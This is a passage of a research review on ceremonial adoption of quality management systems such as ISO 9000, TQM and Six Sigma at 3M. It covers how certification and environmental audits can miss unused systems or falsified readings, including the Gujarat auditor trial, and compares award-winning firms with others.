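Guler and colleagues analysed 468 observations, each of one country in one year. They allowed for lasting differences between countries, so their estimates rest mainly on how each country changed over time, and they measured every influence a year before the certificates it is meant to explain. They used government consumption as a share of GDP to represent the state's weight as a buyer, and the stock of foreign direct investment as a share of GDP to represent foreign multinationals. Other things equal, a country had roughly 4.5% more certificates the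 following year if its government consumption was 10% higher, and about 3.6% more if its foreign investment was 10% higher.

They measured the influence of trading partners by adding up, over all partners,

certificates in the partner country × (partner's share of the country's trade)².

Squaring the share gives close partners most of the weight. If a country does half its trade with a neighbour that has 10,000 certificates, the neighbour contributes 10,000 × 0.5², or 2,500. A partner with 20,000 certificates but only a tenth of the trade contributes 200. When this sum was 10% higher, the country had about 7% more certificates. Countries also followed others that traded in the same kinds of goods, even if they sold to different customers, but that effect was smaller, about 1.4%.

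Some of these results are firmer than others. Foreign investment and trade ties stayed significant under every statistical method that Guler and colleagues tried, while government consumption and similarity of traded goods lost significance under one of them. European Union membership had no detectable effect. This is odd because EU directives did much to promote the standards, although most of that influence may have come before 1993.

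Technical knowledge is the influence most relevant to ceremonial adoption. If firms wanted certificates to run their plants better, certification should have grown faster where more people understood production and quality control. In the main analysis it did not. Guler and colleagues suggest decoupling as one possible reason, since a firm that doesn't intend to use the system doesn't need engineers who understand it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they measured knowledge by counting scientific articles on operations, engineering, manufacturing and quality. That number changes slowly, so a method that relies on changes within each country over six years has little variation to analyze. The effect of knowledge did appear under two of the alternative methods.

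The analysis also starts six years after the first certificates, so its results may not hold for the earliest adopters. Because Guler and colleagues had data on countries, not individual firms, they couldn't check whether the firms that sold to multinationals were the ones that became certified.

Some evidence from firms fills that last gap. Guler and colleagues cite a 1991 survey in which more than half of the large firms questioned in five European countries required certified supplies. They also cite a study by Anderson, Daly and Johnson of 514 certified and 1,965 uncertified firms in the United States and Canada. Regulation and customers' requirements both went with certification there, which fits the country results. So did earlier adoption of TQM, which fits them less well, because it suggests that many certified firms already had an interest in quality before anybody demanded a certificate.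 (A firm that collects one quality label may of course just be collecting the next.)

### Four types of certified firm

In *ISO 9000*, Boiral and Roy (2007) surveyed 872 certified firms in Canada. They used factor analysis, which combines questions that respondents tend to answer alike into a few scales. For example, "our customers demanded it" and "our competitors had it" might form one scale, and "we wanted fewer defects" might belong to another. Boiral and Roy sorted the firms by motive into four types (quality enthusiasts, ISO integrators, ritual integrators and dissidents) and compared the benefits and organizational problems associated with each.

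The kind and strength of a firm's motives played a key role in how well implementation went and whether certification caused problems. This is some evidence that certified firms should not be treated as one group and that motives still matter after certification. It is broadly consistent with Kennedy and Fiss, who found that hospitals' motives were related to how much they implemented.

The typology sorts firms by why they sought certification, which doesn't show whether they use the system, so ritual integrators aren't necessarily ceremonial adopters, despite the name. The number of firms in each type would also be hard to interpret as a rate of ceremonial adoption, because motives are a matter of degree and the count depends partly on where the researcher draws the lines. All 872 firms were certified, so the survey can't show how they differed from firms that considered the standard and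 decided against it.

Results may also shape how managers remember their motives. A manager whose firm benefited from ISO 9000 may remember having wanted better quality all along, while one whose firm got only paperwork may remember that a customer forced it on them. Either would produce a link between motive and benefit even if the original motives had made no difference.

### What executives can and cannot report

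Most of these surveys' evidence on motives comes from managers answering for their own organizations. Few chief executives will admit on a questionnaire that they started a quality programme for show. They also have to recall why a whole board made a decision, perhaps several years earlier, when its members may have had different reasons.

Random mistakes of this kind weaken correlations, so they could be hiding some of the link between timing and motive. There is a standard correction for this, which divides the share of variance explained by the reliability of each measure (the part of the variation in the answers that reflects real differences). Suppose only half of the variation in stated motives is real, and 80% of the variation in stated dates. Kennedy and Fiss's 4% then becomes

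0.04 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.10.

Even with rather poor measurement, the date of adoption would account for about a tenth of the differences in motive, and the conclusion would not change much.

A shared bias is more serious. If nearly every chief executive gives the respectable answer that the hospital wanted better care at lower cost, early and late adopters will look alike whatever their real reasons, and the correction won't fix this. Kennedy and Fiss's finding that economic gain mattered equally to both groups is vulnerable to this bias. Their finding about implementation is less vulnerable, because if all the executives had given the same answer, their answers could not have correlated with what their hospitals did. But the same person often describes both the motive and the programme, and an enthusiast may exaggerate both.

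A chief executive can answer some survey questions more reliably than others. They can find out how many staff attended a course from the personnel department's list, which a researcher could ask to see. The start date of a programme is probably in the minutes of a board meeting. But the chief executive may not know whether the nurses on a ward still count late doses or stopped a month after the course.

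## Interviews and observation inside adopting firms

A researcher who wants to know whether nurses still count late doses can visit the ward and ask them. For a long time, few researchers did anything like this. Heras-Saizarbitoria (2011), in *Internalization of ISO 9000*, noted that most researchers studying ISO 9001 relied on managers' opinions, without asking employees or observing the work. Studies based on interviews and observation cover few organizations, but they allow researchers to trace how daily work diverges from the quality system.

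### How success stories shaped TQM

In *The rhetoric and reality of total quality management*, Zbaracki (1998) studied TQM in five organizations through interviews, internal documents and observation. According to *Rhetoric vs. Reality*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's notes on the study, he chose organizations with little in common except TQM. Some were commercial and some governmental, they had adopted it for different reasons, and some had only just started. A pattern found in all five is therefore unlikely to come from one industry or one stage of a programme.

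Zbaracki interviewed 9 to 16 people in each organization and concluded that there were two versions of TQM. The technical version is a set of methods for studying and improving work, while the rhetorical version is what people say about TQM, especially their stories of its success. He modeled how the rhetorical version affects the technical one.

Managers first hear about total quality management (TQM) through rhetoric. A hospital director, for example, hears at a conference how another hospital halved its waiting times, but probably doesn't hear about the projects that failed.

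The managers then build their own programme out of this rhetoric. The technical version spreads less easily at this stage, because many people don't know what TQM is and are intimidated by its technical elements, especially the statistical ones. A ward team might readily use the Pareto chart but avoid the control chart, which plots a count over time with limits that show how far it normally fluctuates. Suppose the ward has 50 late doses in the week before its project and 44 in the week after. If late doses occur independently, a count that averages 50 has a standard deviation of about 7, so a drop of 6 could easily be chance. Without a control chart, the team will probably report a 12% improvement instead of waiting for more data.

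Finally, managers present their own rhetoric of success. They share the successes and keep quiet about the failures, because a reputation for quality is part of what they wanted from TQM. This can mislead people even when every story is true. Suppose twenty hospitals each run ten projects, three succeed at each hospital, and each hospital presents its best two at conferences. The audience hears forty success stories, although 140 of the 200 projects failed. The next director starts from these stories, and the cycle repeats.

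Zbaracki describes the process as repeated variation, selection and retention, terms borrowed from theories of evolution. Managers and staff try various elements of TQM, take up some and keep some of those. The elements they keep in speeches may differ from those they keep in their work. This gap widened as the cycles went on, and in some of the organizations workers had little idea what TQM was.

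This supports Meyer and Rowan's expectation that organizations in a field will look alike on paper while their work varies. It is also another reason to distrust surveys of managers, because a chief executive who answers one after several of these cycles may sincerely describe a programme that exists mostly in the organization's own success stories.

### Partial quality management

In *Partial Quality Management* (1995), Peter Kolesar, a professor at Columbia's business school, had already complained of the same gap in American companies. He had consulted at length for about a dozen firms, and over ten years he and his students had also seen TQM at first hand in roughly 40. Almost every time he looked closely, he found that the firm did much less than it announced.

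One of his five main cases is a health care company whose products could injure or kill customers if defective. Quality was officially its highest value, but plant managers' bonuses and careers depended on beating the budgeted cost per unit. The company spent heavily on training lower-level employees to solve problems in teams, but did not change how it managed the plants to let employees use the training. A year later, internal auditors found almost nobody using it. One plant had revived the process in the weeks before their visit, but this did not fool the auditors or the staff. Senior managers did not react to the auditors' report.

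An aerospace company announced a target of 3.2 defects per million in everything it did, while one of its divisions supplied another with circuit boards that failed at a rate of nearly 150,000 per million. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because each board has many places where something can go wrong. If there are 500 such places and 15% of boards fail, the rate is about 325 defects per million opportunities, which is still a hundred times the target. The division that made the boards paid for the chips but not for rework, so it kept buying cheap chips, most of which failed their tests. Inspectors in the other division routinely replaced these chips with better ones before testing the boards. Each division began a statistical study of the problem without telling the other.

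At an information technology firm, the sales staff could not understand the elaborate programme, and in that culture nobody could admit it. They filled in the forms used for the quality measures and sold exactly as before. At a forest products company, the chief executive started TQM after hearing a speech by the head of another large company, much as in the first stage of Zbaracki's model. Four months later he announced large job cuts. When a newly trained quality engineer asked him, about a year into the programme, what the group could best do for the company, he answered, "Keep that tonnage up."

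The remaining company was well known for benchmarking, the practice of comparing one's own work with the best elsewhere. Few of its managers could name anyone who did their group's job better, and the company did not use such comparisons systematically in its planning.

These companies announced TQM partly because they were imitating others and wanted a good name, but Kolesar's evidence suggests that the circuit boards stayed bad because bonuses, budgets and production targets continued to reward the old behaviour. A manager in the health care company who took the quality policy seriously could have lost money by doing so.

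Kolesar suspected that many people inside such firms knew about the gap but kept quiet because criticism was dangerous during job cuts. Outsiders usually got in only briefly or under a promise of confidentiality, and often when the firm wanted to look its best, such as during a review for the Baldrige Award, the American national quality prize. Many early advocates had once been critics of management but now belonged to a TQM establishment.

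His essay has no stated method for choosing or comparing cases, and he accepts that his might be special. He also says that worthwhile things were happening under TQM, but complains that few programmes came close to what their founders intended. He is describing partial adoption, which is a weaker charge than ceremonial adoption.

### What employees say away from work

Olivier Boiral, a management scholar in Quebec, got around the silence that Kolesar describes by holding almost 50 interviews with managers and employees away from their workplaces for *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage* (2003). He did so because firms have a commercial stake in the standard, which encourages people to speak of it uncritically. A technician at Aldermoor who fills in six months of gauge readings in one afternoon might mention it to a researcher in a café, but she has little to gain by mentioning it in the meeting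 room with the quality manager next door.

The people Boiral interviewed gave sharply contrasting and often critical accounts, and much of the support for ISO 9000 was superficial. He sorted them into three groups by their opinions of how their organizations had implemented the standard. Quality enthusiasts often used the same rhetoric of success as the managers in Zbaracki's study. Ceremonial integrators, who went along with the system but gave it little more than outward support, and dissidents, who opposed it, did not share this rhetoric. A researcher who meets only people chosen by the firm could easily mistake the enthusiasts' account for everyone's.

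These three groups are made up of people, whereas the later survey by Boiral and Roy sorted firms. One firm can contain all three groups, in which case a single label for the firm hides their disagreement. If Aldermoor's quality manager is an enthusiast, the technician a ceremonial integrator and the foreman a dissident, the gauge records may be good in the weeks when the quality manager checks them and poor in other weeks.

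Boiral compares certification to a rite of passage, which people in the different groups handle with different strategies. A driving test is such a rite. The candidate makes a show of checking the mirrors while the examiner watches, and this earns him a license regardless of how he drives the next day. In a firm, even a dissident may help to pass the audit, because colleagues' jobs depend on the certificate.

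A researcher who interviews people away from work can't ask to see the gauge records or watch someone take a reading. Employees with a grievance may also be more willing than contented ones to give up an evening to talk about a quality standard. Boiral's interviews are therefore better evidence that critical views exist, and of how people reason about the system, than of how common those views are.

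Employees can also be right that nobody uses a system day to day and still overlook what it has achieved. Boiral's 2007 study of nine organizations certified to ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001, found real technical gains even though daily practice remained decoupled from the written system. Suppose a plant preparing for certification lists every chemical it stores, discovers a tank with no basin underneath to catch leaks, and builds one. Within a year, the monthly inspections have become ceremonial, with staff ticking the sheet without going to look at the tank, but the basin still catches leaks.

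Gains from setting up a system can therefore last after a firm stops using it, at least where they consist of equipment or a better layout, but gains that depend on continued attention, such as accurate gauges, will probably fade.

### Outside pressure and internal causes

In *Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises*, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral (2015) concluded that firms tended to adopt the standard symbolically in response to circumstances inside the organization, more than to adapt to outside pressure. This challenges the expectation, drawn from institutional theory, that symbolic adoption occurs mainly where outsiders demand a certificate the firm doesn't want. The study used 65 interviews with general managers, middle managers and employees at eight Spanish firms that had long held the standard. That is about eight interviews per firm, enough to compare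 a director's account with those of the people who keep the records.

They compare the certificate to a university degree, since two graduates with the same degree may have learned very different amounts. The standard is flexible enough that two firms with the same certificate can work in very different ways. These differences are hard to see because the firms face similar outside pressures and talk in similarly optimistic terms.

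This result doesn't rule out an effect of outside pressure. If all eight firms faced much the same pressure, it can't explain why one uses its complaint records and another doesn't, but it may still be the reason they have certificates at all. Bonuses, workload or managers' interest may then decide whether anybody uses the system. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare firms under strong pressure with similar firms under little or none, and eight cases can't support many such comparisons.

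Pressure may also matter more in some settings than in these eight firms. Ansari, Reinecke and Spaan (2014), in *How are practices made to vary?*, cite earlier research in which decoupling was more likely when a practice had spread by coercion. The company they studied, Hamilton Sundstrand, tried to avoid decoupling. It was an aerospace business of the American conglomerate United Technologies, with sites in 20 countries, and it used its parent's quality system, ACE. It made some parts of ACE mandatory, let sites adapt others, and certified each site at progressively higher levels of achievement. Ansari and colleagues relied on company documents and twelve formal interviews with people chosen largely for their involvement with ACE. These sources are a reasonable basis for describing the company's policy but weak evidence of whether workers followed it.

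A site can depart from the original practice in fidelity, which is how closely its version resembles the original, and in extensiveness, which is how much of the practice it carries out. Suppose Aldermoor, a machine shop, replaces its ten-day design review with a conversation between the machinist and the designer, who both initial the sketch before the machinist cuts anything. Fidelity is low because the template requires a formal meeting, but extensiveness is high because the review now takes place for every order. Someone who checks only whether practice matches the template would wrongly call this ceremonial, when it is more accurate to say that the staff corrected a faulty template.

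### Why a few firms cannot give a rate

These studies are good for learning how ceremonial adoption happens. A single well-documented plant where bonuses reward low cost and workers ignore their quality training is enough to show that this can happen, and how, but not how often it does.

Chance alone leaves a wide margin with so few firms. Suppose a researcher picks eight certified firms at random and finds that four use the system and four don't. The 95% confidence interval for the share of ceremonial adopters among all certified firms then runs from about 16% to 84%. Even if all eight turned out to be ceremonial, the true share could be as low as 69%, because

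0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05,

so a unanimous result would still occur about once in twenty such samples.

The actual samples were not random, which is a bigger problem. Zbaracki chose organizations that differed from one another, and Kolesar reached many of his through consulting. Suppose that one in five firms with TQM has let it become ceremonial, and that these firms are four times as likely as the others to hire a consultant. Among 100 firms, the 20 with ceremonial programs would then supply as many clients as the other 80, so half of the consultant's clients would have ceremonial programs. He could report accurately on every firm he visited and still estimate the national rate at 50% instead of 20%.

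Selection can also work in the other direction, because a firm with something to hide may refuse to let researchers in. We don't know which effect is larger, so Kolesar's remark that he found a gap almost every time is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it isn't enough to estimate the percentage of firms that have one.

### Six Sigma at 3M

Most of the studies above contain little about how a firm's use of its system changes over the years. Canato, Ravasi and Phillips (2013), in *Coerced Practice Implementation in Cases of Low Cultural Fit*, followed 3M, the American manufacturer of adhesives, coatings and Post-it notes, for long enough to see more than one such change. 3M had built its reputation on giving staff autonomy and tolerating mistakes, and its scientists could spend a fifth of their time on projects of their own choosing.

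*Managing long-lasting cultural changes* (Canato and Ravasi, 2015) describes how 3M adopted Six Sigma after growth slowed and the board appointed its first outside chief executive, James McNerney of General Electric. McNerney made Six Sigma compulsory in every unit, including the research laboratories. Training began in the summer of 2001, and by the end of 2004 all of the roughly 80,000 salaried employees had received it. Employees had to complete half a project a year, which counted in their annual appraisal. Six Sigma specialists known as black belts monitored the work and could expect promotion afterwards.

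The method was a poor fit for 3M. It required data before a decision, clear goals and as little uncertainty as possible, but the company's motto was that it is better to ask for forgiveness than for permission. Most employees still adopted it in earnest. They had no choice, some welcomed the added rigour, and the early results were encouraging. The projects reportedly saved about $400 million a year in the first three years.

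Then the gains from additional projects shrank while the controls tightened. The share of revenue from new products fell. Employees complained that the Six Sigma measures had come to matter more than business results, and pointed out that the Post-it, which began with a failed glue, would never have survived the new procedures. Use of Six Sigma gradually became ceremonial. People applied the tools because they had to and found ways around the rules to do what they thought made business sense.

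Bromley and Powell expect closer monitoring to make people follow policies they used to ignore. At 3M, people followed the policy from the start, and it worked for a while. They began to evade it as it came to seem useless or harmful. McNerney had designed the appraisals and promotions to prevent that, but an employee can deliver a half-project a year without believing in it.

McNerney left for Boeing in June 2005. His successors let project managers adapt the analysis to each case, dismantled the Six Sigma division, and kept Six Sigma only in manufacturing, mixed with other methods. But Canato and Ravasi continued the study to 2008 and found that some people who had disliked the method were using its tools unprompted, and were somewhat surprised to be doing so. Staff now calculated the risks of a decision and later checked whether the results matched their expectations. In units where staff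 had resented the standard templates, they now valued them as a common language between research and marketing, as long as nobody made them compulsory.

The conclusion depends on the year the study ends. Canato and Ravasi admit that they would have reported a successful transformation if they had stopped in 2004, and a culture that had resisted change if they had stopped in 2006. After studying the company for longer, they and Phillips concluded that the company and the practice had each adapted to the other. Earlier theories had predicted that only the practice would adapt when it fit the company badly.

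The 3M case supports the claim that people who have had to use a quality system properly for some time may keep the useful parts once the system is no longer required. People at 3M who had been going through the motions in 2004 were using some of the same tools by choice in 2008. But they had learned those tools during two or three years of real use before the ceremonial phase, so the case doesn't show that ceremony alone can turn into practice. In the version of Aldermoor where the quality manager writes the procedures alone over a winter, the machinists have never logged a complaint or traced a fault to a supplier. If the boiler maker stopped asking for a certificate, they would have no useful practices to keep.

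Even this claim rests on one company, with no comparison firm. Managers in many firms may have paid more attention to data in 2008 than in 2001, with or without Six Sigma. The evidence for lasting change is also mostly employees' descriptions of how they used to think, and they may have exaggerated how much their thinking changed.

Firms certified to ISO 9001 may change differently. *Internalization of ISO 9001* (Allur, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Casadesús, 2014), a survey over several years, also describes adoption as a dynamic process, in which certification bodies play an important role. No outside body certified 3M's use of Six Sigma, so the company's managers could openly abolish the parts that staff had stopped believing in. Aldermoor can't abolish its internal audit and keep its certificate, so if staff lose faith in the audit, the firm has a reason to keep producing the paperwork for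 it.

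## What certification audits detect

Staff who no longer believe in a procedure can keep producing its paperwork as long as auditors accept it, so how long an unused system stays certified depends on what auditors notice. Evidence on what they notice comes from interviews in certified organizations and from a randomized trial of a related kind of audit, in which researchers sent a second inspector to check the first one's readings.

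### Sixty successful audits

*ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (Boiral, 2012) draws on 60 interviews in 60 certified organizations in Quebec. No interviewee said that the certification audit had gone badly, and more than a third attributed its success to knowing the date and conditions in advance.

If one audit in twenty went badly, a random sample of 60 would contain no bad ones only about 5% of the time, because

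0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Bad audits were therefore probably rare among organizations like these. But every organization in the study held a certificate, so the study excluded any that had failed and given up. A high pass rate doesn't by itself show that auditors are lenient, because firms prepare for months, wait until they are ready to be audited, and are allowed to correct lapses the auditor finds.

The remark about the date is more revealing, because a firm that uses its system every week has less reason to care when the auditor comes, though it will still want the quality manager to be available.

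### How a firm can pass without using its system

One of the weaknesses Boiral found in auditors' work is that their questions are predictable, because they follow a standard that anyone can buy. Aldermoor's quality manager can work out most of the questions beforehand and give the machinists a card with the quality policy on one side and the complaints procedure on the other. The auditor can then tell from the machinists' answers only that they have read the card.

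The visit is also short, usually two or three days, or about 1% of a working year, and the auditor spends part of it in meetings with managers. The auditor therefore has to sample. Suppose six of Aldermoor's sixty gauges are overdue for calibration and the auditor picks five at random. The chance of missing all six is about 58%. A longer visit would make a miss less likely, but only if the firm hasn't used its advance notice to fix the problem. If the quality manager has the six gauges calibrated the week before, an auditor could inspect all sixty and find every one in order, and only the dates of earlier calibrations would show that six had been overdue.

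Auditors spend much of their time on paperwork. A missing signature is easy to prove, whereas the company will dispute a finding that nobody seems to believe in the internal audit. But a calibration record shows only that someone wrote down a number. A technician who fills in six months of readings in one afternoon produces the same record as one who takes them on time.

The auditors also interview few people, and the firm has usually prepared those people well. At Aldermoor they might talk to the quality manager for most of a day and to four machinists for ten minutes each. If the foreman openly calls the system a nuisance, the firm can send him to visit a customer that week, which keeps the auditor from interviewing the most useful witness without anyone having to lie.

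Some firms go further and deceive the auditor, for instance by backdating records. Boiral cautions that such deception was not widespread.

The last weakness is that the client chooses and pays the auditor. A certification body that reports a serious lapse may lose the client to a competitor, and it gains nothing immediate from being strict. Even honest auditors may give a good customer the benefit of the doubt.

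Boiral compares these firms to students who want a degree more than an education. Such students ask what will be on the exam, learn it the week before and forget it afterwards. They haven't cheated, so a stricter invigilator wouldn't catch them. If most firms that pass audits without using their systems prepare this way, anti-fraud measures will have little effect on them.

Boiral interviewed about one person in each organization and had no independent inspection to compare with the auditor's report. The interviews explain how an audit can miss an unused system, but not how often that happens. They also can't show whether auditors overlook the problems or notice them and don't report them.

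### A trial that changed who paid the auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat and, unlike Boiral's work, includes an independent inspection. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

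Regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told the researchers beforehand that the reports were unreliable, although the scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their licences every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm had to give up a plant after auditing it three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

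The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers picked 233 at random for a reformed audit in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued as before. Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in the same places, typically about ten days later. Duflo and colleagues call these unannounced visits backchecks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

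Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of the plants that still had ordinary audits. Pollution varies from day to day, so an auditor's reading and a backcheck can differ even if both are accurate, but over hundreds of pairs they should agree on average.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
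| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess in the auditors' figure | 29 points | 5 points |
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that backchecks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under ordinary audits, at least a third of the readings that auditors called compliant were over the limit (29 ÷ 85), compared with a minimum of about 8% under reformed audits (5.4 ÷ 67).

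The dust readings in the table, which cover fine particles from boiler chimneys, show how the auditors made up their figures. "Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Auditors also put some very clean plants in this range, perhaps because writing down a safe number cost less than measuring and documenting a low one, so those plants got little credit for being clean. The practice became less common under the reform, but auditors still put 39% of dust readings in this range when the backchecks found 14%.

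The same audit firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone might check their work, so the difference did not come from choosing better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years, they found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants with the reformed audit.

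The trial tested the reform as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who gets more money without supervision can keep it or return some to the plant. If auditors face backchecks but plants still choose them, auditors can still win work by being known as lenient. If a regulator assigns auditors but lets the price stay below the cost of sampling, the auditors will still skip it. There is separate evidence for the accuracy bonus. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. That comparison isn't randomized, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

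### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues had pollution measured again. The plants with reformed audits emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the comparison plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, which dropped by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the overall effect is uncertain because it depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

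The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A rough calculation shows how pollution can fall without more plants complying. Biochemical oxygen demand, one of the water measures, reflects how much oxygen the waste uses up as it decays. At plants whose waste water got no further treatment elsewhere, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre against a limit of 30, with a standard deviation of 203. A drop of 0.30 standard deviations, or about 61 milligrams, would be a real improvement, but it would leave a plant that started at the average at 130, still more than four times the limit.

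The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, perhaps because they had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%.

Truthful audits thus changed what plants did because a regulator was ready to act on them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, using figures for the harm from pollution that they call far from definitive.

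### From pollution readings to quality systems

Firms seeking ISO 9001 certification choose and pay their auditors, which is the arrangement the trial changed. Duflo and colleagues believe that this conflict of interest exists in every third-party audit market, which would include any outside evaluators that AI developers choose and pay. Their result makes it hard to argue that professional qualifications and the threat of losing a licence are enough to keep auditors honest, since Gujarat had both. The 29% rate of false audits in Gujarat can't be assumed for ISO 9001, because the price of an audit in Gujarat had fallen below the cost of doing one and, by all accounts, the regulator had stopped taking the reports seriously. In ISO 9001 certification, accreditation bodies oversee the certification bodies, and auditors normally do visit the firm.

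The trial also left in place a weakness that Boiral identified. Only the backchecks were unannounced. Auditors under both sets of rules arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could still run its filters just for the audit. The improvement therefore came from auditors reporting more of what they found, not from catching plants unprepared.

This matters for quality systems because an auditor has to see a problem before being honest about it can help:

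share of unused systems caught = share in which the auditor sees the problem × share of those that the auditor reports.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that auditors see the problem in 40% of firms that don't use their systems and report it half the time, so they catch 20% of these firms. Paying auditors centrally and checking their work might lead them to report everything they see, which would raise the share caught to 40%, but the other 60% would still pass. Unannounced visits that doubled what auditors see, to 80%, would also raise the share caught to 40% if nothing else changed. Both changes together would raise it to 80%. This example shows why the Gujarat reform might achieve less against cramming than it did against false readings.

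Backchecks also depend on findings that a second auditor can verify. If a second auditor goes to Aldermoor ten days after the first and finds a gauge reading 3% high with a fresh calibration sticker, the first auditor has to account for missing it. If the second auditor thinks the management review was a formality and the first didn't, it is much harder to tell who is right. With an accuracy bonus for such judgements, auditors might only learn to guess what their colleagues will write. The reform should therefore carry over fairly well to checks of calibration, complaint logs and delivery records, but poorly to judgements about whether managers mean what they say.

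Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence from a companion study that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in the Gujarat market. The signalling account predicts such a premium, but the premium was plainly not enough by itself to keep auditors in that market honest.

### Promises to self-police

Some firms promise to inspect themselves, with no outside auditor. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act that had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. The plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the plants had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties.

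These two findings can both be true because a plant can be under observation without being under threat. A plant that signs up while a regulator is preparing a case against it may mainly want the case dropped, and would have less reason to keep its promise once that happens. A plant that volunteers presumably already had some interest in complying, and regular inspections then keep the promise a priority. This explanation fits the earlier research that linked coercion to decoupling. However, regulators choose which plants to watch, so closely watched plants may differ from the rest in ways that also affect whether they keep their promises.

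American plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement backed by penalties. In Gujarat, the worst polluters improved the most. The two studies measured different things in different countries, but a plausible explanation for the contrast is that the dirtiest plants in Gujarat faced accurate reports and a regulator that might cut off their utilities, whereas the American plants had only made a promise. If so, self-policing is least reliable at the firms with the worst compliance records.

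### The audit society

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver. Auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to hospitals, teaching, the environment and quality management. Power attributes this growth to political demands. According to Cnam's seminar notes on the book, the growth relies mainly on audits that check systems, as certification audits do.

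Maltby rejects Power's thesis in the title of *There is no such thing as audit society*, but acknowledges that his terms have spread far beyond accounting. Their popularity is not evidence that he is right, and the Gujarat trial is a better test of at least part of his thesis.

The ordinary audits in Gujarat fit Power's description closely. Qualified people filled in a standard form every year and sent it to a regulator that barely read it. The audits continued even though the regulator, the auditors and the plants all seem to have known that the reports were poor, whereas Meyer and Rowan thought that a ceremonial structure survives on confidence and good faith. Because the reports were inaccurate, the regulator didn't use them, which gave auditors little reason to make them accurate. The penalty for failing to submit an audit was enough to keep plants submitting them.

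The reformed audits are evidence against the stronger version of the thesis, that auditing is a ritual by nature. The visits, the forms and many of the auditors stayed the same, but a different party paid the auditors, and audits had a one-in-five chance of being backchecked. With these changes, the reports became much more accurate and the worst plants cut their pollution. Empty audits can therefore result from particular rules that a regulator can change.

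A defender of Power could fairly reply that the Gujarat auditors measured smoke and water, whereas his argument concerns audits of systems, which can't be checked by taking a second reading. The trial can't settle that objection. Researchers would have to send a second team into certified firms unannounced, a few weeks after the certification audit, to see how many of the procedures were still in use.

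## Comparisons of results between adopters and other firms

Researchers can compare the profits, growth or pollution of certified firms with those of similar firms that have no quality system, without inspecting the certified firms again. If adopters do no better, that is consistent with many of them adopting for show, but a sincere programme can also have disappointing results, as Kodak's did. If adopters do better, the cause could be the system, the reputation it brings, or the kind of firm that adopts one.

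### Companies that won quality awards

Any company can announce a TQM programme, so a comparison has to identify the companies that carried one out. In *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?*, Hendricks and Singhal (1997) treated winning a quality award as the sign of an effective programme. Their research covered nearly 600 winners, all publicly traded and three-quarters of them manufacturers, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. The awards came from about 140 organizations, including independent bodies, such as the one that runs the Baldrige Award, and large customers, such as the American car makers, which give awards to their suppliers. Hendricks and Singhal compared the winners with companies of similar size in similar lines of business.

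They followed both groups for ten years, from six years before the first award to three years after it. The winners' operating income (sales minus the costs of production, selling and administration, before depreciation) grew much faster. The mean change was 107% higher than in the comparison group, and the median change was 48% higher. For sales, the figures were 64% and 24%. Some winners did extraordinarily well, which pulled the means far above the medians, so the medians better describe a typical winner.

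The winners pulled ahead only late in this period. During the years in which they were putting TQM in place, up to a year before the award, Quality Digest reports no significant difference between the groups. After that they diverged:

| Change after implementation | Award winners | Comparison companies |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | 91% | 43% |
| Sales | 69% | 32% |
| Total assets | 79% | 37% |
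| Employees | 23% | 7% |

The winners' assets grew almost as fast as their income, so their income per dollar of assets rose by only about 7% (1.91 ÷ 1.79), against about 4% in the comparison group (1.43 ÷ 1.37). Dividing averages gives only approximate figures, but they suggest that the winners mostly became bigger and earned only slightly more per dollar of assets. Hendricks and Singhal also found only weak evidence that the winners controlled costs better.

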